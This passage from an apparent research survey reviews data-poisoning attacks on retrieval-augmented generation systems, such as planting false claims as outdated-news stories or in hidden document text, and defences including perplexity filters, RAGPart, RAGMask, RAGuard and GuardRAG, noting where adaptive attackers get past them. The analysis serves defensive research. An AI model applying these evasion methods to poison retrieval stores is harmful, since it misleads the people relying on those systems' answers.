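Some of the ablation results are hard to believe. Tuned passages without the added sentence, which contained no false claim, still counted as successful on 21% of questions. The paper calls these successes incidental but does not explain how they arose. Adding the false claim to an untuned passage gave a lower success rate, 15%. If some of the successes have nothing to do with the planted claim, the 58% overstates the attack's effect, but the lower rate for untuned passages means that this can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed baseline.

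The search starts from the top-ranked passage and tries to raise its similarity to the question, yet the tuned passage reached the top ten only 85% of the time, even before anything was added to it. The paper says the tuning is meant to keep the passage retrievable once it carries the false claim, not to improve on the original rank. This fits its figures, since untuned passages with the claim reached the top ten for only 38% of questions. But it is still unclear why a search for greater similarity would make the rank worse.

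### ToxicRAG: presenting a falsehood as news

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attack that uses no gradients and needs nothing from the target system. The attacker only has to know the question and plant one document. A language model writes the document as a story in which the correct answer used to be true, but invented events have made it out of date and several authorities now support the false answer. In the Larkfield example, the document would describe 10:00 as the museum's former opening time, so the museum's own website would look old rather than contradictory.

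The attacker then gives a stand-in answering model only the question and the document. If the reply doesn't contain the target answer, the language model revises the document. Like the check in *PoisonedRAG*, this check doesn't test retrieval. It also seems to add little, since Lu and colleagues' unrevised documents did nearly as well.

The reported success rates are 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO, across four answering models with four to eight billion parameters each. A language model judged success, and an answer didn't count as a success if the system had given it before the attack.

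The two higher results come from tiny stores. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half of the store was poison. Five passages chosen at random would contain at least one planted document about 95% of the time, so a retrieval rate of 100% gives almost no information about the attack. On HotpotQA, a third of the store was poison.

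The MS MARCO store had 9,139 genuine passages, about a thousandth of the full collection but enough to test retrieval properly. The table compares ToxicRAG with three earlier attacks, each limited to one planted document per question: PoisonedRAG; CorruptRAG-AK, which presents the correct answer as outdated; and AuthChain, which adds invented evidence and an endorsement. The answering model is Llama-3-8B. The last column is calculated by dividing success by retrieval.

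| Attack | Any planted document retrieved | Success | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 37% | 42% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 83% | 58% | 70% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53% | 69% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 62% | 94% |

ToxicRAG's documents were the hardest to retrieve, but once retrieved they nearly always changed the answer. This fits the method, which checks only a document's effect on the answer. Making the documents easier to retrieve might make the attack considerably stronger, although matching the story more closely to the question's wording could also make it less convincing.

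The comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues ran the attacks separately without fixing the random sampling, so the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. Two of their tables give success rates of 88% and 71% for what looks like the same ToxicRAG test on Natural Questions. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the best earlier attack, which range from 0 to 11 points.

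### Can the attacks be ranked?

None of these four papers compares its attack with Confundo or RIPRAG. *SilentRetrieval* leaves out RIPRAG because of code availability. Pathmanathan and colleagues do compare a trained generator with untrained methods, but only on retrieval. These results don't justify ranking the trained generators above or below the other attacks, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects the success rate:

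| Attack | What the attacker needs, besides planting text | What counts as success | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAGgen | Similarity scores from the target's retriever or a stand-in | The retriever returns a planted document | 70–95% |
| ReGENT | Lists of retrieved passages and use of the answering model | A wrong answer or a changed stance | 40–47% |
| SilentRetrieval | The parameters of the retriever or a stand-in | The answer endorses the false claim | 58%, or 39% on average with a stand-in |
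| ToxicRAG | Nothing from the target | The answer adopts the false claim | 61–91% |

Several groups tested *PoisonedRAG* with one planted text, but their results are not a reliable yardstick for comparing other attacks. On Natural Questions, RIPRAG beat PoisonedRAG by an average of 46 points with three small answering models in the plain system, and ToxicRAG beat it by 53 points with four. However, ToxicRAG was tested in a store with about 120 genuine passages, where its main weakness, retrieval, hardly mattered.

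The measured success of the baseline, *PoisonedRAG*, also depends on the test. Zou and colleagues reported 97% success on Natural Questions, using five planted texts and a string test. *SilentRetrieval* reported 48% for the same method, using one planted text, a different store and answering model, and a judge that looked for endorsement. This 49-point difference is about five times the lead that *SilentRetrieval* reported for its own attack over *PoisonedRAG*.

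## Which processing steps does learned poison survive, and why?

Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed step-by-step tests of texts from a trained generator, Confundo. They changed one part of the target system at a time and left the others at their defaults, with no reranker. The tests show how much each change weakens the attack by itself, but not how much several changes weaken it together. They report exact rates for some tests and only plot the results of the others.

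### Text extraction

Extraction is the step with the least evidence. Hu and colleagues tested Confundo on three question sets, and one of them, OCR-Bench, comes from research on how errors in reading scanned pages affect RAG systems. Confundo beat the older attacks on that set. But they didn't compare clean and badly scanned copies of the same documents, so the result doesn't show how extraction affects a planted text.

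Hu and colleagues also ran a demonstration that depends heavily on extraction. A website owner who doesn't want RAG systems to use a page could add poison texts that browsers don't display. They built a homepage for an invented person, and a RAG system answered 40 questions about that person correctly. After they added hidden poison texts, it could answer only two.

This works only if the extraction program keeps text that visitors can't see. A program that just strips the formatting tags from the page's source code would keep it, but one that works out what a browser would display would remove all of it.

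Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much removing hidden content helps. They planted instructions in a collection of 6,200 social-media-style pages and counted how often the answering model followed them. Removing hidden content lowered the rate from 34% to 12% for one common way of hiding text, and from 30% to 10% for text placed outside the visible screen. It made almost no difference for instructions that used invisible characters, which the model followed 23% of the time until Guo and Wei cleaned up the characters separately. About half of the pages carried visible versions of the instructions, which may be why the rates did not reach zero. With defences in place, visible instructions in the body text accounted for 49% of the remaining failures.

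Many extraction programs keep hidden text. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 ways of covertly altering Word, web and PDF documents on five popular document loaders, and reports success in 74% of 357 scenarios. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examines ten programs that extract text from Office files. It identifies 19 places where at least one program picks up text a reader wouldn't see, and 12 where at least one drops text a reader would see.

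Li's tests are closer to poisoning than those of Guo and Wei, because Li planted false claims instead of instructions. Li uploaded a report with hidden false claims to four chat assistants, ten times each, and asked for a summary. The claims misled Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot every time, but never ChatGPT. These trials didn't involve retrieval, so they show only that a hidden claim can reach the model and change what it writes.

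Rejecting every file with hidden content would also block many ordinary ones, because Li found speaker notes in 71% of ordinary presentations and hidden text in 7% of ordinary Word documents. Li's program, Prism, uses the file's markup to work out what a reader would see, and passes on only that.

Most poisoning attacks, however, plant ordinary visible sentences, and a program that keeps visible text will keep those too, unless it loses them by accident. Several of the Word extractors that Li tested skip footers and text boxes, so a false claim planted there would never enter the store. None of these three studies used texts from a trained generator, and Confundo's training doesn't simulate extraction, so there is no reason to expect its texts to survive extraction better or worse than any other short passage.

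### Chunk size

Confundo had the highest success rate at every chunk size Hu and colleagues tried. Its rate fell slightly as the chunks grew, while the rates of some older attacks rose.

Larger chunks are less likely to split a short planted text, and they surround it with more of the host page. For a 40-token text, moving from 128-token to 512-token chunks lowers both the chance of a split and the text's share of its chunk from about 30% to about 8%.

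For Confundo, the surrounding text seems to matter more than cuts do. Its fragment rule trains the generator to write texts that still work after a cut, so Confundo gains little when cuts become rarer. Older attacks that fail when cut gain much more, such as AuthChain, whose texts are usually too long for a 128-token chunk but would often fit into one of 256 tokens.

This example uses invented numbers to estimate the effect of the surrounding text. Suppose a question asks for a museum's opening times. A planted text of about 40 tokens has a similarity of 0.80 to the question, and the rest of its page has a similarity of 0.30. If a chunk's similarity is roughly the average of its parts, weighted by length, the chunk containing the planted text scores 0.46 at 128 tokens and 0.34 at 512. A genuine page about the museum loses less as chunks grow, because the text around the opening times is also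 about the museum.

Hu and colleagues report only success rates for this test, so the drop may have come from retrieval or from the answering model, which received more unrelated text in each passage.

Nie and colleagues found the opposite trend for CRCP, which did better with larger chunks. The two results are compatible, because the largest chunks Nie and colleagues used, at 512 characters, hold about as much text as Hu and colleagues' default 128-token chunks. CRCP also plants whole documents made of self-contained passages, so a larger chunk contains more poison rather than more of someone else's page. Success may rise until a chunk can hold all the planted text, then fall slowly as other text fills the rest of the chunk.

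In Guo and Wei's tests, changing the chunk size from 256 to 768 moved the success rate of planted instructions by no more than about two percentage points. Their chunks overlapped, which would have protected short texts from being split, whatever the chunk size.

### Unfamiliar retrievers

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo's texts on three retrievers not used in training: the dense retriever e5-base-v2, the keyword retriever rank-bm25, and the open-source hybrid engine DSRC. All three returned nearly all the planted texts.

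Confundo's reward includes part of the BM25 formula, so its training partly accounted for keyword search. The e5 model is therefore the clearest test of whether the texts work on an unknown dense retriever. But e5, like the three training models, is a fairly small public model for English text, so the result doesn't show how well the texts would work with the much larger embedding models that some systems use.

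Training on three models helps because it rewards wording that scores as relevant in all of them. Suppose one phrase raises a text's similarity to the question by 0.15 in the first model and does nothing in the other two, for an average gain of 0.05. Another phrase raises the similarity by 0.10 in all three, for an average gain of 0.10, so the generator learns to use that one. A generator trained on the first model alone would learn to use the first phrase, which works only on that model. This fits what Hu and colleagues saw when they trained on one model at a time.

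Some independent evidence suggests that texts close to the question survive retrieval best. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on a shopping assistant, where a seller edits a product description so that the assistant recommends the product. Earlier tests assumed that the retriever would still return the edited description. When Yin and colleagues rebuilt the index and reran the search, about a fifth of the edited descriptions dropped out of the retriever's top ten.

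Product descriptions edited with the help of a language model survived in 88% to 95% of cases, compared with 71% to 77% for gradient-based edits and 59% for a fixed block of instructions, which diluted the description with text unrelated to the product. The attack with the highest survival rate tended to repeat the shopper's query. Confundo's retrieval reward also favours overlap with the query, although its texts state false facts rather than promote products.

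### More retrieved passages

Retrieving more passages makes a planted text more likely to be retrieved, but it also gives the answering model more genuine material. Since the retriever already returned nearly all of Confundo's texts, retrieving more passages could hardly help the attack. Planting several texts per question also brought only marginal gains, probably for the same reason.

Confundo still far outperformed the older attacks when Hu and colleagues increased the number of passages. They conclude that its poisoned texts dominate the answer even among many genuine passages.

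That conclusion depends on what the extra passages contained. Hu and colleagues used three passages by default because that number gave the best results on their questions. If a fourth or fifth passage had often supplied a missing answer, a higher number should have done better, so the extra passages may have offered little competition.

### Reworded questions and passages

Users reword questions by chance, and some operators deliberately reword text to try to break whatever pattern makes a poison text work. With Llama3-8b as the answering model, Hu and colleagues found that Confundo's success rate fell from 88% to 81% when they paraphrased the questions, to 76% when they paraphrased the retrieved passages, and to 73% when they paraphrased both.

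The fall from 88% to 81% suggests that the 7% loss Hu and colleagues report for Confundo on reworded questions is in percentage points. The 40–50% loss they report for older attacks could be in percentage points or a proportion. They give both losses in the same sentence, which suggests the same unit, but they say elsewhere that slight rephrasing can cut an attack's effectiveness by half, which sounds like a proportion. Confundo loses much less than the older attacks on either reading.

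Rewording a question can change which passages the retriever returns, and Confundo's rewording reward is designed to handle this. The system rewords passages only after retrieving them, so the 12-point loss must come from the answering model. Rewording passages leaves most attacks intact because a competent paraphrase of a false statement, such as that the Larkfield museum opens at 13:00, is still false.

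Some of the 12 points may come from lost repetition. The Confundo text that Hu and colleagues publish repeats its claim, and a paraphrase might state it only once, but they don't test this explanation.

With Qwen3-8b as the answering model, rewording both questions and passages lowered Confundo's success rate only from 88% to 83%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the attack does better with this model because its generator is also a Qwen3 model. But without rewording, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions with either answering model, so the shared model family gave it no advantage there.

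### Reranking

When Hu and colleagues added a reranker to their system, Confundo succeeded on 78% of questions and AuthChain on 55%. Without the reranker, the rates with Llama3-8b were 88% and 54%. They conclude that reranking has little effect because the order of the passages barely changes the answer.

This is true of AuthChain, but Confundo lost ten points to reranking, more than it lost to reworded questions. If the reranker changed only the order of the passages, the order must sometimes have mattered. In Yin and colleagues' shopping assistant, the answering model was more likely to recommend an attacked product when it was sixth in the list than when it was tenth. A planted text could lose influence in the same way when a reranker moves it down the list, even though the model still reads it.

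By contrast, Nie and colleagues found that older attacks lost most of their success in their system, which used both chunking and reranking. Three differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The reranker in Hu and colleagues' system reordered passages that the answering model was going to read anyway, while the one in Nie and colleagues' system chose a smaller number of chunks from a larger set. If the Larkfield retriever returns three chunks and the reranker puts the planted one last, the model still reads it. But if the retriever returns 20 chunks and the reranker keeps three, a planted chunk with a low score never reaches the model.

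Yin and colleagues measured these effects separately. They gave the answering model ten products in the retriever's order, then the same ten in the reranker's order, and then only the reranker's top five. Reordering raised the average success rate of seven attacks by 16.5 points, and cutting the list to five then lowered it by 4.6 points. The effects varied widely between attacks. Cutting the list lowered one attack's success rate by 17 points, to below its rate with no reranker, but barely affected another because the reranker nearly always moved it into the top five.

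The gain from reordering probably doesn't carry over to Confundo. Yin and colleagues always attacked the product in tenth place, so reordering could only move it up or leave it there. Reordering can't raise a poison text that already ranks first, but it can lower it. Their reranker was also a general language model, which can follow instructions hidden in a product description, while Hu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues used rerankers that only score relevance.

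Other tests suggest that removal alone only moderately weakens an attack when the planted passages reach the reranker whole. In *SilentRetrieval*, a small reranker that chose the top ten passages lowered the attack's success by 10.7 points, far less than the collapse Nie and colleagues report. PoisonedRAG also did better against Lv and colleagues' rerankers than in Nie and colleagues' system.

| Test | Attack | Change to the system | Effect on success |
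|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | AuthChain | Reranker reorders the passages | 54% to 55% |
| Hu and colleagues | Confundo | Reranker reorders the passages | 88% to 78% |
| Yin and colleagues | Seven attacks on product search | Reranker reorders ten products | Up 16.5 points on average |
| Yin and colleagues | The same seven attacks | System then keeps only five | Down 4.6 points on average |
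| *SilentRetrieval* | SilentRetrieval | Reranker chooses the top ten | Down 10.7 points |
| Nie and colleagues | PoisonedRAG, with GPT-4o on Natural Questions | Chunking and a reranker that removes chunks | 88% to 13% |

Chunk size explains little of the disagreement. A reranker that removes passages would do more damage if the chunks were very small, but Nie and colleagues' main comparison probably used their largest chunks, which are close in size to those in Hu and colleagues' system.

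Nie and colleagues tested neither AuthChain nor Confundo. AuthChain surrounds its false answer with supporting evidence and an appeal to authority, so a fragment of the text may still read like a direct answer to the question. A PoisonedRAG text supports its answer in only a sentence or two, so it can lose less and still work.

AuthChain's steady result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reranker had few opportunities to disrupt the attack. In Hu and colleagues' system, AuthChain failed on 46% of questions before they added the reranker, probably in part because chunking nearly always split its long texts. Fragments that didn't reach the top three had already failed, and the reranker couldn't remove those that did.

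The difference between reordering and removing therefore explains the small effect that Hu and colleagues saw, but it doesn't fully explain the large effect that Nie and colleagues reported, which remains an outlier.

It is also unclear how Confundo would do against a reranker that removes chunks. Its reward contains no reranker term, and CRCP did much worse without one. But Confundo's reward favours short, fluent texts that answer the question directly, and rerankers tend to score such texts highly. The host page could still lower the score, because the reranker scores the whole chunk, and up to two-thirds of it may be about something else.

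RIPRAG offers some indirect evidence that training can produce texts that get past such a reranker. The rerankers in its target systems removed most candidates, and a removed text earns no reward for success, so the generator can adapt to the reranker without a separate reward term for it. But Lv and colleagues planted their texts whole, so their results don't test whether a text can survive both chunking and reranking.

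### Different answering models

Hu and colleagues tested Confundo with several answering models: Qwen3, Llama3-8b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a DeepSeek model that their reference list identifies as a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. The attack's success rate ranged from 86% to 92% across these models.

The stand-in model used to judge the texts during training, Qwen3-0.6b, has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models it stood in for. Its weakness may have helped, because a model that small is likely to miss a claim that is only implied. The generator is therefore rewarded for stating the target answer plainly, and larger models can understand a plain statement too.

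The questions probably helped as well. One question in the Harry Potter set asks which school house has the ball during a game. The answer changes from scene to scene, so a model can't give it from general knowledge of the books, and a retrieved passage about a different moment wouldn't clearly contradict a false passage. A large model has no advantage over a small one if neither has a good reason to doubt the planted text.

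Other studies found bigger differences between models on questions about general facts. RIPRAG did much worse against DeepSeek-v3.2 than against smaller models, and in Yu and colleagues' tests, Confundo-style texts misled GPT-4o far more often than DeepSeek-Chat. A model may be able to answer many of these questions from its training data or from the other retrieved passages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only large commercial model that Hu and colleagues name, and Google has released newer models since. Their 86–92% result is good evidence that a generator trained with one small model can mislead quite different models when the planted text is the main source of an answer, but it is weak evidence about current models that have other grounds for rejecting the planted claim.

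## Can poisoned passages be removed before the model reads them?

A filter has no independent source of facts, so it can't check whether the Larkfield museum opens at 10:00 or 13:00. It has to look for side effects of poisoning, such as odd wording, a few words that account for most of a passage's similarity to the question, or several passages that agree too closely. Attackers can train generators to avoid some of these side effects, and genuine passages sometimes show them too.

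### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter discards passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. It works best against gradient search, which often replaces ordinary words with ones that don't fit the sentence. Using the small language model GPT-2, Pathmanathan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 143 for genuine documents from Natural Questions. A gradient search raised it to 989 when tuned on the Contriever retriever and to 5,726 when tuned on ANCE. Documents with the question copied into them scored 119, and AdvRAGgen's paraphrases scored 74. Any threshold that keeps typical genuine documents will therefore also keep these two kinds of poison.

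Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, found that a filter of this kind missed 41% of PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions. The filter also discarded 20% of genuine texts when the store contained no poisoned texts.

Confundo's texts are harder still to catch this way, because the generator's reward includes low perplexity. They average about 13, compared with 23 for the Harry Potter dataset. (Perplexities from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the language model that measures them.)

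These texts are more predictable than ordinary prose, so an operator could try discarding passages with unusually low perplexity. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Pathmanathan and colleagues test such a filter, but it would probably perform badly, for three reasons.

Two averages don't show how much the distributions overlap. Plenty of genuine text is very predictable, including legal boilerplate, standard notices, famous passages that the language model has memorised, and anything that another language model wrote. Short factual notices that users often want, such as a list of opening hours, may be among the first removed. If the Larkfield system discarded the most predictable 2.5% of its 40,000 chunks, it would lose 1,000 chunks, nearly all of them genuine.

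Poisoned text is also harder to detect by its perplexity when it sits inside an ordinary page, because the filter scores both together. If a 40-token poisoned text with a perplexity of 13 shares a 128-token chunk with ordinary text at 23, the chunk's perplexity is about 19. The filter could measure shorter windows, but perplexity varies more over short windows, so there would be more false alarms.

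Finally, an attacker could train the generator to write text of normal perplexity instead of the lowest possible. The search in *SilentRetrieval* already does something similar. Its texts are nearly as predictable as genuine passages, so setting an upper or lower limit on perplexity would not separate the two well.

### RAGPart: split, average and vote

RAGPart, one of Pathmanathan and colleagues' two defences, changes how the retriever represents documents. It relies on the fact that any part of a genuine document usually has a vector similar to that of the whole. Contriever's developers trained it to produce such similar vectors by treating random excerpts as equivalent to the documents they came from. However, poison that makes an unrelated document retrievable may sit in only one or two parts of that document.

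The defence works in four steps:

1. Split each document into N parts.
2. Embed each part separately.
3. Average the vectors of every possible combination of k parts.
4. Search once with each combination, and return the documents that appear most often in the results.

In this invented example, N is 3, k is 2 and each search returns one document. The numbers are similarities to the question about Sunday opening.

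| Document | Parts 1, 2, 3 | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 1 and 3 | Parts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine museum page | 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tram page with the question pasted into part 3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Page that gives the false time in every part | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The museum page ranks above the tram page in all three searches because averaging dilutes the pasted question. But the page that repeats the false time ranks above both in every search, because it has no irrelevant text to dilute it.

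Pathmanathan and colleagues' own mathematics points to the same weakness. They suppose that a combination favours the attacker only if it contains at least two poisoned parts, and that the defence holds if fewer than half of the combinations do. With one planted document that has n poisoned parts, the number of bad combinations is

C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The terms after the first minus sign remove the combinations with no poisoned part and those with exactly one. With five parts in combinations of three, there are ten combinations. Two poisoned parts make three of them bad, so the defence holds. Three poisoned parts make seven bad, and it no longer does. If every part is relevant to the question, all ten are bad.

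Confundo's training favours texts that still work after being cut, and CRCP builds documents from passages that each make sense alone. Either kind of text could defeat RAGPart if planted as a separate document. A Confundo text inside a longer page would be less effective. Dividing a 128-token chunk into five gives parts of about 26 tokens, so a 40-token text would span two or three of them, which is at the limit in this calculation.

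### RAGMask: remove the words that matter most

RAGMask acts after the first search, which retrieves more documents than the system needs. It masks one short span of each document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If masking a span lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, RAGMask deletes that span. It then ranks the shortened documents again and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

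Suppose the tram page with the pasted question scores 0.62, and covering the question lowers the score to 0.15. RAGMask deletes the question, and the page drops out of the results. However, a genuine page's score may also depend on one phrase. If covering "open on Sundays from 10:00" lowers the museum page's score, RAGMask deletes the words that answer the user's question.

The permitted drop therefore matters a lot. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested AdvRAGgen on the finance questions in FiQA, with spans of ten tokens:

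| Drop needed to delete a span | AdvRAGgen's success | Clean questions with a correct document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 74% |

Without a defence, the retriever found a correct document for 74% of clean questions, so the last setting apparently deletes almost nothing. Yet AdvRAGgen's success rate at that setting was 57%, far below the 95% that Pathmanathan and colleagues report for the undefended system, and they don't explain the difference. Masking itself may account for only the fall from 57% to 7%.

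### What the two defences achieve, and what they cost

This table averages results across the four retrievers in the main tests, using the version of RAGPart with five parts in combinations of three. The attack figures show how often the retriever returned a planted document. The last row shows how often it returned a correct document when the store held no poisoned documents.

| | Natural Questions: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
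|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 44% | under 1% | 3% | 54% | under 1% | 1% |
| Gradient search, words spread out | 40% | 3% | 6% | 53% | 2% | 3% |
| Question copied in | 71% | 1% | 6% | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| AdvRAGgen | 80% | 5% | 7% | 90% | 9% | 6% |
| Clean questions | 74% | 49% | 61% | 59% | 39% | 44% |

Both defences stop nearly all of these attacks. On clean questions, RAGPart reduces successful retrievals by a third and RAGMask by about a fifth to a quarter, although Pathmanathan and colleagues say that both preserve retrieval. With ANCE on Natural Questions, RAGPart cut the share of questions for which a correct document was retrieved from 55% to 18%. Few operators would accept that loss across all questions to protect against an attack that may never happen.

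RAGPart may also be more complicated than it needs to be. In a separate test on FiQA, Pathmanathan and colleagues averaged all five parts into one vector, which leaves one combination and so no vote. AdvRAGgen succeeded in 7% of cases, compared with 14% for combinations of three, and retrieval on clean questions was the same. The simpler version also needs one vector per document instead of ten.

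The larger gap is that the planted documents were about unrelated subjects, and the attacker only had to get them retrieved. A false statement about Sunday opening is already close to the question without any added trick. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail against such a document. In their example, a text that puts Mount Everest in Spain is about the right subject, and a retriever cannot detect that it is false. They argue that only a later stage can deal with it. The low success rates in the table therefore apply to irrelevant documents disguised as relevant, which Confundo and RIPRAG do not produce.

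AdvRAGgen comes closest, because it can work the subject of the question into a whole paraphrase, and on both question sets it got past RAGPart more often than the other attacks did. But its generator trained against an undefended retriever, so its training did not reward evading either defence.

### Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard

Cheng and colleagues propose RAGuard, which combines perplexity with similarity. It retrieves three times as many texts as the system needs, so that more genuine ones are available, and splits each text into two halves. For each half, it calculates f, the average of −log(probability) per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It then calculates three numbers:

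- difference = f(first half) − f(second half)
- maximum = the larger of f(first half) and f(second half)
- similarity = sim(question, text)

To decide what counts as unusual, RAGuard calculates the same numbers for 1,000 texts drawn at random from the store. It removes a retrieved text if its difference falls in the highest or lowest 2.5% of that sample, or if its maximum or similarity falls in the highest 2.5%. The system then answers from the highest-ranked texts that remain.

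Splitting a text helps when only part of it is hard to predict. If two equally long halves have perplexities of 300 and 25, the whole text scores about 87 and would pass a filter with a threshold of 100. RAGuard would detect the large difference between the halves and the high maximum. A text whose halves are both easy to predict passes these two tests, and Cheng and colleagues say that a low maximum is no concern. RAGuard would therefore depend mostly on the similarity test to catch a fluent text from a trained generator.

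That test can't work quite as Cheng and colleagues describe it. Their Natural Questions store holds 2,681,468 texts, so about 67,000 are in the top 2.5% for similarity to any given question. The 15 texts that the retriever returns are the most similar, so nearly all of them would exceed the threshold, genuine or not. Yet the reported false alarm rate is low, so they must have set the threshold in some other way.

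With five PoisonedRAG texts per question, RAGuard missed 4% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and removed 3% of the genuine ones. GPT-3.5 answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, compared with none without a defence. On MS MARCO and HotpotQA, RAGuard missed 8% and 6% of the poisoned texts, respectively. Cheng and colleagues also report that it withstood two attacks designed to evade it.

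### RIPRAG against three defences

Lv and colleagues put RAGuard in front of a trained generator, along with two defences that change the search. Query rewriting has a language model rephrase the user's question, in case the poison depends on the question's exact wording. HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) has a language model write an imaginary answer passage, then searches for similar texts. Its inventors meant it to improve retrieval, but it could also weaken poison that imitates the question.

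The target was the hybrid system, with InternLM2.5-7B as the answering model and one planted text per question. The table shows attack success rates, meaning how often the system gives the target answer.

| Questions | Attack | No defence | Query rewriting | HyDE | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 39% | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| | RIPRAG | 62% | 51% | 60% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 59% | 60% | 58% | 11% |
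| | RIPRAG | 86% | 78% | 78% | 13% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 42% | 36% | 33% | 11% |
| | RIPRAG | 58% | 42% | 33% | 16% |

Query rewriting lowered RIPRAG's success by 8 to 16 points. HyDE had little effect on Natural Questions but eliminated RIPRAG's advantage over PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO. A poisoned passage that says the museum opens at 13:00 on Sundays is still relevant to a reworded question, and it closely resembles the hypothetical answer HyDE would generate about Sunday opening. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with five planted texts, rewording the questions raised the share of correct answers from zero to only 18–29%.

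RAGuard was much more effective, but less so after Lv and colleagues increased the number of weights that RIPRAG trains in its generator. RIPRAG leaves the original language model unchanged and trains an adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights. Doubling a setting that controls the adapter's size raised the attack's success rate against RAGuard from 10% to 28% on Natural Questions, from 13% to 23% on HotpotQA and from 16% to 26% on MS MARCO.

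Lv and colleagues describe this as nearly linear growth and conclude that the size of the adapter, rather than the method, limited RIPRAG. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and Lv and colleagues don't report how the larger adapter performed without a defence. It may have made the generator better in general rather than specifically better at evading RAGuard.

In every case, RAGuard still prevented more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Lv and colleagues don't report how often it also removed genuine passages from their system.

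### Comparing passages with each other

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe an unrelated defence with the same name. It has two layers. The first trains the retriever to rank a genuine passage above a language model's falsified rewrite of it. The second tests how much each retrieved passage affects the answer. The model answers once with all five passages, then five more times with a different passage left out each time. Each passage gets a score:

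score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + λ × fall in uncertainty.

The similarity is between the answer from all five passages and the answer without the passage being scored, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A change in uncertainty counts only if leaving the passage out makes the model more certain. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again from the rest.

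If one planted passage makes the Larkfield system answer 13:00, leaving it out brings the answer back to 10:00, so it should score highest. If two planted passages both say 13:00, leaving out only one does not change the answer, which Kumar and colleagues call the method's central weakness. A second problem is that "13:00" and "10:00" may produce very similar sentence vectors, even though the difference is all that matters to the visitor. The method can also remove a genuine passage if it is the only one that answers the question.

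In Kumar and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the leave-one-out layer reduced attack success to zero. But the undefended attacks had succeeded only 3–10% of the time, and all of them used the group's own rewritten passages. With 10% of the passages poisoned, the reported success rates of 10.1% for the ordinary retriever and 7.2% for the trained one fit seven and five successes out of 69 questions. If so, training the retriever stopped two attacks, and zero successes out of 69 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The group tested neither PoisonedRAG nor a trained generator, and they list tests on established attacks among their priorities. The defence also requires six calls to the answering model for each question.

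*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for planted passages that agree with each other. It retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the similarity of their vectors. Among groups of three or more, it deletes the most suspicious one, judged by how large, tightly packed and close to the question it is. With five PoisonedRAG texts per question and Llama-2-13B answering, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 80% to 2%.

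A single text from RIPRAG or Confundo can't form a group of three. A worse problem is that several genuine passages can form one if they agree. If four websites give the museum's opening time as 10:00 in slightly different words and one planted page says 13:00, GuardRAG might delete the four genuine pages and keep the planted one. Jiao and colleagues tested part of this problem by adding paraphrases of correct passages to a store with no poison. GuardRAG removed 36% of the genuine passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

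In principle, an operator could combine the two methods, since leave-one-out testing handles a single planted passage and grouping handles several that agree, but two planted passages could still escape both.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

A defence tested only on existing attacks may be detecting features that attackers could easily remove from their texts. A trained generator can learn to avoid these features without knowing how the filter works. When training uses the target system's answers, as in RIPRAG, a text that the filter removes earns no reward for success, so training shifts the generator towards texts that pass the filter.

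An attacker with no access to the target could test poisoned passages on a copy of the defence. The perplexity filter in Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard needs only GPT-2 and a sample of ordinary text, both easy to obtain. The copy's thresholds wouldn't match the target's exactly, but a passage that passes the copy's filter by a wide margin would probably pass the target's too.

Jiao and colleagues found that an attacker who put in more effort could get more poison past GuardRAG. Splitting five planted texts into two dissimilar groups barely helped, and GuardRAG still held the attack's success rate to 6%. They then wrote 15 candidate texts per question and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less alike. The success rate rose to 23%, and the share of poison that GuardRAG removed fell from 99% to 72%. This attack only chose among existing texts. A generator trained to write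 dissimilar ones might do better, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test that.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RAGuard against attackers who tried to evade it, and judged it resilient. RIPRAG later did better against RAGuard with a larger adapter, so a defence that resists one adaptive attack may still fail against another. A more informative test would let the attacker's generator train against the defended system and report success after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. It would also report accuracy on clean questions with the filter at the same setting, since any filter can stop poison by discarding nearly every passage.

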